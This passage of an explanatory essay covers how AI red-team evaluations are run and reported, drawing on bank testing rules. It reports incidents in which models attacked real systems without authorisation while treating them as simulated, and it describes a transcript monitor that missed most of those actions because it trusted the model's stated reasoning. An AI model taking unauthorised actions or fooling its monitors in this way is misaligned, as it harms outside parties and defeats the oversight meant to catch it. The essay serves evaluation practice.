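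In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it attributed them partly to reckless pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but it would have been unwise to rely on one to stop Mythos 5.

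Monitoring can also fail if it relies on the tester's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation as evidence that the actions were harmless. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably catch this behaviour.

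Better isolation would probably have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident at the AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and it also took unauthorised actions. Evaluators can often avoid connecting a model to the internet by putting imitation companies and invented leaked passwords inside a sealed network. The model can then use stolen credentials without harming anyone, and evaluators learn about a method that a simpler sealed exercise would leave out. If a test needs the real internet, the owners of every system the model may attack have to agree, and technical controls have to block all other systems.

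### What a report should disclose

Readers can't interpret a test unless they know where the testers had help and which methods they never tried. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires testers to list the leg-ups they received, their departures from the plan and the targets they failed to reach. They should also say how skilled an attacker would have to be to carry out the attack. If they were imitating a state but an intermediate hacker with existing tools could have done the same, the bank's problem is more urgent than the scenario suggests. They also describe the impact each weakness would have had without the limits of a test.

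An AI evaluation could disclose the same things in a short table. This one describes an invented evaluation of a hosted assistant.

| Adversary's step | What testers did | Reason | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy twenty stolen accounts | Used twenty accounts from the provider | Buying them is a crime | Their price, and how soon the owners would notice |
| Get past refusals | Used a model without refusals | To measure capability separately | How hard the refusals are to beat |
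| Make a dangerous pathogen | Did similar work with a harmless virus | The real task is dangerous and illegal | Whether the adversary could get materials and a laboratory |
| Bribe an employee | Nothing | The provider did not arrange a substitute | Whether bribery would defeat the safeguards |

A report is most likely to leave out the last row, because there is no result to put in it. Yet that row is the most useful to the next evaluator, because it shows that the provider could have supplied an employee's account. The reason for each omission also matters, because a step omitted as illegal for testers can be granted to them or replaced with a proxy, whereas a claim that a step is too difficult for this adversary needs evidence.

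The Bank of England says that some CBEST scenarios can't go ahead for ethical or legal reasons, and that attacks meant to overwhelm a network may be out of scope. Testers can sometimes get to the point where they could cause serious damage and stop there. The Bank acknowledges that this is less informative than a full test and encourages firms to explore such scenarios separately.

A public report can disclose that testers received staff accounts without explaining how to corrupt the staff, and a regulator can read the full version. The Bank of England publishes common weaknesses from its tests without naming the banks. It also expects testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a bank of manipulating a test's scope to leave out vulnerable systems. Outside evaluators of AI models could have a similar duty when a developer refuses to give them access that a criminal could buy.
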